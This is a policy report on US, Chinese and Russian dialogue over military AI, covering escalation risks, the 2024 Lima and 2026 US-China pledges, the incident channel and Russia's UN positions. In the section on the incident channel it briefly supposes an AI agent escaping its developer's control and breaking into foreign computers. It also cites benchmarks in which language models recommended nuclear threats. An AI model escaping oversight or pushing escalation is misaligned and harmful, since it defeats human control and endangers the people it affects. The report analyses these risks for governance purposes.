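# US, Chinese and Russian dialogue on military AI, and NATO consultation as a starting point

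## What is the proposal, and what would count as success?

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, in intelligence analysis, decision support, cyber operations, autonomous weapons and nuclear command. The United States, China and Russia are all pursuing it. Since about 2021, a number of American analysts and advisers have urged the three governments to discuss the danger that the technology could start or widen a war none of them wanted. Some also suggest that Washington first settle a position with its NATO allies and then take it to Beijing and Moscow. This first step, allied consultation, means discussion among NATO governments to shape a national or common position before or during talks with others.

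The talks aim to reduce risk by making accidental or unintended war less likely. Governments have two main ways to do this. The first is arms control, in which they agree to limit the possession, deployment or use of weapons. These limits usually require verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitment. The second is confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notice of exercises or visits by observers, which make governments' intentions clearer without restricting their forces.

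### Three uses of military AI

SIPRI (2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguishes between deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, and accidental escalation follows from a mistake or an unauthorised act. Talks on military AI mostly concern the last two, and how AI could lead to them depends on what it is used for.

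The most widespread use is decision support, in which software organises data for commanders, predicts what may happen next or recommends a course of action. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes Pentagon officials who said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. One of them credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day.

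Decision-support software could contribute to escalation in a crisis. For example, a state might move its mobile missile launchers out of their garrisons to protect them. If its rival's software flags the movement as preparation for an attack, an officer with little time might accept the warning, and the rival might raise its own alert. The first state could then take that alert as proof of hostile intent. SIPRI gives two reasons to think this plausible. Such systems predict physical events, like the impact point of a missile, much better than they infer intentions. People under pressure also tend to accept a machine's output without scrutiny, which is known as automation bias.

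Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are now entering this kind of work. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight of them on 151 expert-written scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. These differences between models show that the choice of supplier can change the advice. The rates do not predict what a staff tool would advise in a real crisis, because the benchmark tested general-purpose models choosing from a fixed list of options.

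Autonomous weapon systems are commonly described as weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated them (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). Suppose two navies send uncrewed boats to patrol the same disputed strait. One boat's software classifies a sharp turn by the other as an attack run and fires, and the second boat fires back. The boats are already fighting by the time an officer on either side looks at a screen, and neither government ordered it.

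Another, slower danger of autonomy is that better sensors and self-guiding weapons may help a state find and destroy a rival's missile launchers or submarines, and a rival that fears losing them has a reason to use them early. Conventional weapons can pose this threat. SIPRI notes that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. Specialists call this overlap of conventional and nuclear forces entanglement, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) counts it among the three most critical categories of AI-related nuclear risk.

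Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. The obvious accident is a false alarm, in which an early-warning system mistakes sensor readings for incoming missiles with high confidence, and a president has only minutes to decide whether to launch before they would land. Something similar happened without AI in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged an alarm to be false and did not pass it on. The risk is greatest for states that keep forces ready to launch on warning, as Russia and the United States do.

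The standard answer to all three dangers is human control, the requirement that a person make a given military decision or be able to stop it. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having promised it in some form for nuclear use. States disagree about what it requires in practice. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, some want "meaningful human control" over each use, while others say the right amount of control depends on the circumstances. In 2025 most states in the talks endorsed the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", though Bruun and colleagues record that the United States denied that existing law requires this. Human approval may also not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions, as witnesses argued at a congressional hearing in September 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster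 than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. SIPRI takes a similar view of decision support in the nuclear field, which it considers a problem mainly because it erodes the conditions people need to exercise judgement, and less because it removes people.

### The proposals of 2021

John Allen, a retired US Marine general who then headed the Brookings Institution, and his colleague Darrell West made one of the fuller early cases for talks. Allen and West (2021), in *It is time to negotiate global treaties on artificial intelligence*, took the post-war treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as their model and set out six principles for agreements on AI in war:

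- build human rights, accountability and the protection of civilians into military decisions that use AI;
- keep people in charge of the final decision on missile launches, drone attacks and large military actions;
- keep AI algorithms out of operational nuclear command and control;
- refrain from unprovoked digital attacks on critical infrastructure and from stealing vital commercial data;
- publish more about how AI-based weapons perform in safety testing;
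- create oversight, including periodic site inspections, to check compliance.

Some of the principles are much harder to adopt than others. A government can announce the second immediately, but the sixth would require it to give foreigners access to its weapons programmes.

Allen and West argued that democracies should gather their "moral strength" by agreeing norms among themselves, which would put them in a better position to negotiate with China and Russia. They noted that NATO and the European Union were already holding consultations on AI norms, and NATO adopted its own principles later that year. But they thought China and Russia also had to take part in talks, and warned that the alternative was a situation in which democracies are "self-constrained but adversaries are not". These two points are somewhat in tension, because common norms strengthen the democracies' negotiating position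 but also become a unilateral restraint if no negotiation follows.

They also wrote that agreement would be much easier before armed forces had fully fielded AI and built it into their planning. Judging by Maven's user numbers, that moment has largely passed for American decision support. Anyone who now proposes a long round of allied preparation has to show that it is worth further delay.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise on keeping the American lead in the technology, reported in the same year. It was far more sceptical of treaties. Its chapter on the subject, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons on the grounds that states could not agree what to ban, that nobody could check compliance, and that Russian and Chinese commitments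 "likely would be empty ones". Yet it still wanted Washington to talk to both. It made five recommendations:

- declare publicly that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China for matching pledges;
- discuss AI's effect on crises in the existing US-Russian Strategic Security Dialogue, and create an equivalent with China;
- develop standards with allies for building, testing and using these weapons;
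- research technical means of verification;
- research ways to stop the weapons spreading.

In the proposed talks with Moscow and Beijing, each side would explain where it saw a risk of a conventional conflict escalating fast, and the United States would press the case for rigorous testing. In time the three might negotiate an "international autonomous incidents agreement", with operating rules for autonomous systems modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. They might also build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems, which would block certain escalatory steps until a person approved them. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) describes a November 2020 meeting at which outside arms control experts urged the commission's representatives to support both tripwires and talks with Russia and China.

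How could the commission dismiss one set of Russian and Chinese promises as empty and go looking for another? NSCAI conceded that nobody could verify a pledge on nuclear authorisation either. Its defence was that a state's incentive to build risky automated command systems falls when it is confident that its rivals are not building them. The commission called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, which is not quite right, and the difference matters. Let *p* be the probability, in one government's estimate, that its rival will hold back from automating. Let *G* be how much better off that government is holding back than automating if the rival holds back, and *L* how much worse off it is holding back than automating if the rival automates. Holding back is the better choice when

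*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

In a true prisoner's dilemma *G* is negative, which means a state does better by automating even if its rival holds back, so even a credible promise of restraint would not change its choice. The commission's argument needs *G* to be positive, which game theorists call an assurance game. That seems to fit nuclear launch, where a machine's error could destroy the state that built it. It fits autonomous drones much less obviously, because being the only side to have them may be a real advantage. The two positions can therefore be consistent, though the commission did not explain why. It did admit one gap in its argument, which is that a government might automate launch authority because it trusts a machine more than its own officers to carry out the order, and a promise from Washington would not change that. According to public reports cited by the commission, Russia once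 installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorisation.

The commission's pledge is also narrower than the Allen and West principle, which would keep AI out of operational nuclear command altogether. The pledge covers only the decision to launch and allows AI in early warning, where the commission thought it could help weed out false detections.

Neither text says that the United States should settle a position in NATO before it approaches China and Russia. Allen and West come closest, but they mention NATO as one body among several and want agreements soon. NSCAI lists both talks with rivals and work with allies, without requiring either to come first. The NATO-first sequence is an interpretation of proposals like these, not an adopted policy of the United States or NATO.

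### A scale of outcomes

Whether "dialogue" is achievable depends on its goal. The governments might talk without accepting commitments, or accept commitments that no one could verify, so this report uses a five-level scale to distinguish these outcomes.

| Level | What the governments do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Officials discuss military AI with each other | Whether they agree on anything |
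| Shared statement | They endorse the same words, for instance on human control of nuclear use | What the words require in practice |
| Incident channel | They keep an agreed line for reporting a dangerous event that involves AI | Whether they will use it, and believe what they hear |
| Confidence-building measures | They routinely notify or show each other certain activities, or follow agreed rules of behaviour | What each side may build and deploy |
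| Verified limits | They restrict possession, deployment or use, and can check compliance | What to do about a violation |

Strictly speaking, an incident channel is also a confidence-building measure, but it has its own level because it requires much less of a government than regular disclosure outside a crisis. The levels are ordered from least to most demanding, and governments need not reach them in that order. For example, two states could set up a channel without ever agreeing on a statement.

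Contact here means contact between governments. Track 2 dialogue, in which experts and former officials meet without negotiating for their governments, can prepare for such contact but does not count as contact itself. *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) describes confidential Track 2 meetings among experts from the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France). The experts found common ground on human oversight of nuclear decisions, but their conclusions were not binding. Official contact can also be unproductive. In June 2026 the UN held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports that Russia attended although it had voted against the resolution that convened them, China attended and backed a new UN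 process, and the United States stayed away.

Each side may understand the words of a shared statement differently. States broadly agree that humans should control nuclear decisions, but SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* finds no consensus on how to define that control or put it into practice. Washington and Beijing issued statements on AI in 2024 and 2026. An incident channel, by contrast, would need staff on duty at both ends, a shared understanding of what counts as an incident, and a government willing to tell its rival that its own system has failed.

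Even if a channel exists and a message gets through, the government receiving it must still decide whether it is true. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) built this problem into 21 simulated nuclear crises between language models. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose move was replaced knew it was an accident. Across the games as a whole, threats drew counter-escalation more often than compliance. Simulations with language models are weak evidence of how governments behave, but governments would face the same asymmetry, since a channel lets one side explain an accident without proving it was one. Regular notifications before anything goes wrong would give the other side something to check the explanation against, but they would require disclosures that a government willing to have a hotline may well refuse to make.

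Unlike everything below them, verified limits require more than goodwill. All three governments could sincerely agree to install tripwires, for example, but none could confirm that the others had done so. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no method yet exists for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues suggests that such a method may be far off. They put every prompt to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Even an inspector with free access to the model, which no rival is likely to grant, would have got at least two different answers to more than half of those prompts.

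## What have the United States and China agreed about military AI?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had published one statement about military AI in matching words. It dates from November 2024 and concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 they started a new dialogue on AI and agreed to set up an incident channel. Their leaders may also have agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself, but the public account of that pledge comes from the US Treasury Secretary. None of these steps included a way to check compliance.

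Governments rarely publish transcripts of such meetings. Each side issues its own summary (a "readout") or a fact sheet of results, and can leave out whatever does not suit it. A government can more easily disown a commitment that appears only in the other side's account than one in its own, so differences between the two accounts are worth tracking from meeting to meeting.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

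President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, and the Foreign Ministry led for China. They issued no joint statement. According to the White House, the two sides explained how each approached AI safety, and the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said its delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Neither account mentioned the other side's complaint or nuclear weapons.

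Early that month, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, had already publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitment to leave decisions on nuclear use to humans. In 2021, NSCAI had recommended seeking such pledges. China responded on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House, both leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ..." (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The White House said they also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's published account included both points.

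Because the two governments agreed only to "maintain" human control, neither had to change a system or a procedure. Like the pledge that NSCAI had proposed, the sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not earlier stages such as early warning. Neither text defined human control or provided for any follow-up. Still, the sentence offered some of the reassurance that NSCAI had hoped for from such pledges, because China had not previously endorsed this restraint jointly with the United States.

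Biden left office two months later without a second round of the Geneva talks.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. AI and cybersecurity were on the original agenda, but technology received little attention, according to *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing yields modest results* (2026) by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It lists an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods, renewed access for American beef and two new boards for trade and investment.

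The governments had nevertheless agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety following the summit, with few details announced, as Chow (2026) reported in July in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. A Chinese academic commentary from Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with making strategic dialogue on AI more pragmatic. The fact sheet did not mention the planned talks.

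In the fact sheet, the two presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The 2026 texts use this phrase for the whole relationship, including trade. A reader might take it as a commitment about weapons, because in nuclear arms control strategic stability usually means that neither side gains by striking first. Liu (2026) compared the two readouts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that the phrase had two meanings: "Washington came away advertising deals. Beijing came away advertising a doctrine." The American text of May based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", but by September the White House had adopted the fuller Chinese formula, which puts "respect" first. Nothing about AI in the armed forces accompanied the change.

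### The September dialogue and the incident channel

The new talks began in New York on Sunday, 20 September, four days before Xi met Trump in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American team and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese one. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also names the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, but no military officer or defence official. The talks were mainly about trade. China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), called the AI discussion the first "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", then in its eighth round.

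The new talks therefore differed from those in Geneva, which diplomats and security officials had led. It is less clear whether they replaced the Geneva talks. On 28 September a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, which had run the Chinese side in 2024, offered to keep communicating with Washington through the "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI and similar frameworks. That could refer to the new talks or to a separate diplomatic track that Beijing would like to revive.

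In New York, the Americans proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI-related incidents that threatened national security. Bessent, quoted by Lonergan, said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The presidents endorsed the idea that week, and this time the two official texts nearly match. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not a particular level of ability. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the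 same dialogue and channel as its seventh item.

The American and Chinese accounts differ slightly. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The next exchange is due "in" November in the Chinese text and "by" November in the American one.

A more serious gap is that neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what kind of notice each side would give. The surrounding debate suggests that officials had cyberattacks in mind at least as much as weapons. Chow links growing official concern in both capitals to Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic released in April and that showed an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. An AI agent that escapes its developer's control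 and breaks into foreign computers would seem to count as an incident. It is harder to say whether a navy would have to report that its patrol boat's software had misread another ship, or whether a Treasury official would hear about it in time.

After the eight items, the Chinese ministry adds a commitment more obviously suited to the patrol boat case: the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". It does not connect the memorandum with AI. The September results therefore put AI in a channel negotiated by economic officials and military crises in a memorandum that the armed forces had yet to finish, although an accident caused by military AI would belong to both.

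Beijing's text on human control was broader and vaguer than the one from Lima. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) reports Xi's view that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should prevent its misuse. Lonergan sees a similarity to the Lima text, but it is slight, since the passage on AI mentions neither nuclear weapons nor armed forces. She also observes that China sees the security risks of AI partly as risks to the regime and the Communist Party, so "human control" in a Chinese text may refer as much to governing AI at home as to restraining weapons.

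### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on a limit to military AI, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the commitment in more than one way, saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

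The Chinese readout does not contain this pledge. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions or attribute even the general statement to Trump. The leaders may have discussed military action and Xinhua may have chosen a milder summary, or Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a more specific promise. The published accounts do not show which happened.

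The wording matters a good deal, because the different versions would permit very different weapons.

| Wording | Published by | What it rules out, read literally | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima) | Both governments | A machine ordering a nuclear strike | AI in early warning, targeting and advice |
| Humans involved in any military decision AI makes (Shenzhen) | Bessent | Weapons that choose and attack targets alone, including air defences in automatic mode | How much involvement is enough |
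| No autonomy for major military actions (Shenzhen) | Bessent | An AI system starting a large strike by itself | Small engagements, and the meaning of "major" |
| AI always remains under human control (Shenzhen) | Xinhua, as Xi's position | Nothing specific | Whether it covers the armed forces at all |

Either military can hardly have accepted Bessent's broadest version of the pledge. Air defence systems have had automatic modes for decades because some missiles arrive too fast for an operator to approve each shot, and neither country has announced that it is giving them up. The version limited to "major" actions is more plausible but much less useful for preventing accidents. An exchange of fire between two uncrewed boats in a disputed strait could start a war, but the pledge would not have prohibited the first shot, because the exchange would be a minor action by almost any definition.

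The word "involved" is weak too. An officer who approves a list of targets that software has compiled is involved in the decision, even if he has only a few seconds for each one. Most present uses of decision support would already comply with the pledge. Neither side has explained how the pledge would work, as Udinmwen noted more than a week after the meeting in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

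The Shenzhen meeting may still have extended the discussion beyond nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence covered only nuclear use, but Bessent described a principle that also covers conventional operations. If Beijing published that principle in the same words, even with "major" undefined, it would be the first limit on conventional military AI that both governments had stated together. Chinese officials could publish it without any military disadvantage, which makes its omission from their readout more noticeable.

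It is also unclear whether the dialogue itself met again in November. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on about 10 November, said the dialogue had been established and the two countries "are establishing" the channel. The channel was evidently still unfinished more than six weeks after the presidents had endorsed it. Neither Xinhua's readout from Shenzhen nor the Reuters story on Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue or any attendees. The Korea Times had suggested in September that "the next exchange" might simply mean the presidents' own meeting. If so, the governments kept their timetable, but with a conversation between the two leaders instead of a working session where specialists might have defined an incident.

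The presidents expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to discuss trade there, including the final form of a tariff reduction and the future of a trade truce. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so a wider agreement on the technology at the summit looks unlikely.

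### What the talks are worth

Two weeks before Shenzhen, Lonergan judged that the September steps were confidence-building measures rather than arms control. She argued that the dialogue and the channel would not hold back innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and that they had no means of enforcement or verification. She thought such voluntary measures could still lower the risk of inadvertent or accidental escalation.

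The Shenzhen pledge does not change that judgement. It is closer to a limit on use than anything agreed in September, but it has no agreed text, definitions or checks, so it is only a statement of intent. Lonergan's term is, if anything, a little generous for a channel that in November was still unfinished and had no published definition of an incident. So far the two governments have made contact, agreed on one shared statement and promised a channel.

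Lonergan explains why the two rivals would want even this limited agreement: each faces a trade-off between winning the competition over AI and reducing its dangers. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of technology. Yet both governments worry about AI in decisions on nuclear weapons, and a 2021 Chinese position paper on military AI warned of strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts. Measures that might prevent a disaster without putting either country at a disadvantage are an easy place to start.

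Some former American officials make a more self-interested case. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. According to Chow, she called continued dialogue a matter of self-preservation for the United States, and asked whether Americans wanted to lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument does not depend on China keeping any promise, and it would justify meeting even if no agreement resulted.

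However, Chinese officials can read Chu's remarks too, and if they believe the Americans have come to find weaknesses, they will prepare their delegation to reveal as little as possible. American officials will do the same if they suspect the Chinese of that motive. Intelligence gathering is therefore a poor basis for an incident channel, which depends on each side being candid about its own failures. It is still a good reason for Washington to attend meetings, because even guarded officials disclose something through the questions they ask and the dangers they choose to raise.

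One of the two main worries among opponents of talks is that dialogue will make the United States lose its lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, came close to this view when he wrote in September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", though he said in the same post that the United States was committed to dialogue. China's stated goal is the kind of global governance he rejected. When its Foreign Ministry welcomed the dialogue on 28 September, it also called for a global system of AI governance with the UN at its centre, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

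The steps taken so far seem unlikely to slow American developers. A communication line does not restrict models or chips, and a ban on machines starting major operations would take away an option that the United States has shown no wish to use. Bessent made much the same point about Shenzhen, saying that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and he insisted in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead. The worry about slowing developers would be more reasonable if Washington traded away something else, such as its chip controls, to keep the talks going.

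The second worry is that the talks produce only words, and the record supports this worry more than the first. The Geneva talks had no second round, and the two governments did not follow up on Lima by settling what human control required. September's channel was still being set up in November, and the most ambitious pledge of the year is missing from the Chinese readout. Still, the two governments held three summits in about six months in 2026, and they are talking more than they did in 2025. AI was absent from the American text of the first summit but prominent in Bessent's account of the third. So far they have not used the talks to settle the practical details that would make their commitments useful in a crisis, such as who answers the line and which events they must report.

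### Chips and the trade truce

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, in part to hold back Chinese military AI. This makes the talks awkward, because Washington is asking Beijing to help manage the dangers of a military technology while trying to limit Beijing's access to it. Xi seemed to object to this in September when he told Trump that the right course was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other".

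China has wanted relief from these controls throughout, and protested about them in Geneva in 2024. After the Beijing summit, the Washington think tank CSIS judged in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing was trying to buy time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. BOFIT recorded no resolution on chips at that meeting. In November, Ng reported from Shenzhen that the dispute was still open, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The Americans have their own grievance. Before the Beijing summit, Kratsios wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

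One danger is that either side makes the talks conditional on the other's concessions. Beijing could offer to discuss military AI in return for better chips, or walk out when Washington tightens chip restrictions. What happened in November is some evidence against a walkout. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi still met Trump three days later and, by Bessent's account, agreed to the pledge on military action.

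China may have had less reason to retaliate than the Americans assumed. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was the H200, which he called Nvidia's second-tier product, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own. He thought those companies were probably many years behind. Asia Times (2026), however, found a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If the commentators are right, an American offer to relax the controls in exchange for a military commitment would be worth more now than in a few years. Nothing in the public record suggests that Washington is considering such an offer.

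The AI talks take place inside the trade talks. Bessent and He meet often, and both have direct access to their presidents, which a group of specialists on military software would probably lack. But this also ties the AI dialogue to a trade truce that could lapse. ChinaTechNews' *'Let's race, not wrestle'* (2026) reported that the two governments extended the truce in September by only two months beyond its November expiry and left its future to later bargaining. If that bargaining fails, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs. The crisis memorandum between the two militaries would be less affected by such a dispute, and it could cover accidents involving AI if the negotiators chose to include them.

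## Where does Russia stand, and is there a forum for all three?

Russia takes no part in the US-Chinese dialogue on AI. It is willing to discuss military AI with other governments, but it opposes new restrictions and insists that states decide by consensus, which would give it a veto. In 2026 it also stated, apparently for the first time, that humans keep the decisive role in its handling of nuclear weapons. All three governments take part in an expert group in Geneva, the UN General Assembly and the P5 process. None of these forums looks ready to produce commitments among the three. In the expert group and the General Assembly, Russia and the United States have recently sided with each other against the majority.

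### What Russia accepts and what it opposes

Russia set out its position most fully in a paper for the UN's informal exchanges of June 2026. The Russian Federation (2026) does not object to a multilateral dialogue on military AI, as long as governments make the decisions by consensus and outsiders such as companies and campaigners only advise. It is willing to discuss how existing law applies, what the basic terms mean, autonomy in the use of force, and AI that directly supports combat. It would also discuss transparency and confidence-building measures, but any exchange of information would have to be voluntary.

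Russia is much less open to rules. A year earlier, in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, it said it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or bans on weapons that use AI, and called even talks on "rules of behaviour" premature. Read literally, that would exclude the agreement on autonomous incidents that NSCAI proposed in 2021, which would consist largely of such rules. The 2026 paper adds that states should not discuss prohibitions until they agree on basic terminology, including a definition of AI. Since Russia would have to consent to the definition too, it could postpone that discussion indefinitely. Russia also opposes "arbitrary international oversight", so it would object in principle to the site inspections that Allen and West wanted, which would also be difficult in practice.

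The two papers are more accommodating on human control than they first appear, and also vaguer. Russia calls human control an important constraint but leaves its form to each state. The methods it lists include limits on target types, area and duration of use, as well as testing, operator training and the ability to switch a system off. Some of these would make accidents less likely. A patrol boat that can fire only in certain waters for a few hours has fewer chances to start a fight. But Russia would count those limits as human control even if nobody was watching the boat. In its 2025 submission, Russia asks that "a human operator or the upper-level control system" be able to intervene, which seems to allow one machine to supervise another.

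Russia rejects terms that most other states use, including "meaningful human control", the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and "reliability" as a standard. It argues that these terms are subjective and have no basis in law, although its own list of control methods begins with reliability. It applies the same argument to REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Russia calls the summits "destructive" and asks who decides, and by what criteria, whether a state's use of AI is responsible. The question is fair, because no treaty defines the word. However, Russia's alternative is for every state to judge its own conduct, which would reassure rivals even less.

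Russia prefers the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons. It suggests taking questions outside the group's remit to the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes all UN members and makes recommendations. Both bodies work by consensus. Russia opposes creating a new UN working group, citing the UN's shortage of cash, and adding AI to the agenda of the deadlocked Conference on Disarmament. In 2024 it called it counterproductive to move discussion of autonomous weapons from the Geneva group to any other platform, "including the UN".

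Russia has made talks on nuclear arms conditional on Ukraine and NATO, but neither the 2025 nor the 2026 paper mentions them. This suggests that Russia would discuss military AI on easier terms, though the papers concern large multilateral meetings, where Russia gives up little by taking part. Moscow does not offer in either paper to discuss the subject with Washington alone.

### A Russian statement on nuclear decisions

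Russia's UN papers on military AI do not address the decision to use nuclear weapons, but its national report for the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference does. According to the commentary *Messages from Moscow* (2026), the report restates that the Russian president makes this decision. It also says that Russia ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict control by its highest military and political leaders, and calls this approach "an absolute constant". The commentary's author, who generally argues from a NATO standpoint and is critical of the rest of the report, had not seen such a statement from Russia before and found it encouraging.

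Russia's statement is comparable to those of the other four, though they differ in scope. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the Trump administration repeated the core of that promise in May 2026. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning and assessment that a president receives before deciding. China's Lima statement covers only the decision itself. Russia's phrase "in the field of nuclear weapons" could cover more than any of these, but "decisive" involvement leaves room for a good deal of automation around the human. Russia does not explain whether an automatic launch system, like the "dead hand" it reportedly once installed, would meet that standard.

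Russia also describes what it says it already does and promises nothing to other governments. In that respect its statement is weaker than the Lima sentence, which Washington and Beijing at least affirmed together. The Arms Control Association calls the overall agreement "broad but loose". In July 2026 it found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on putting the principle into practice.

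A joint P5 statement on human control would therefore require almost no policy change from any of them. The difficulty seems to be that the nuclear powers prefer to write such promises themselves. *Messages from Moscow* notes that a Mexican-sponsored resolution on AI and nuclear decisions passed the General Assembly in late 2025 despite opposition from Russia and other nuclear-weapon states.

### After New START

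New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each check the other through inspections, data exchanges and notifications. Pugwash (2026), an organisation of scientists that works on disarmament, notes that its expiry followed the loss of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019.

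The treaty's expiry ended the legal limits, but most of the checking had already stopped because Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Mallory Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, said in an interview with Kimball and Giacomo (2024), *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, that American intelligence believed Russia had stayed within the limits up to the end of 2023, but that Washington was less confident in that judgement without the treaty's procedures. The two countries had thus lost much of their practice in exchanging sensitive military information before the treaty expired, and any American proposal for disclosures about AI would have to start without much of that practice.

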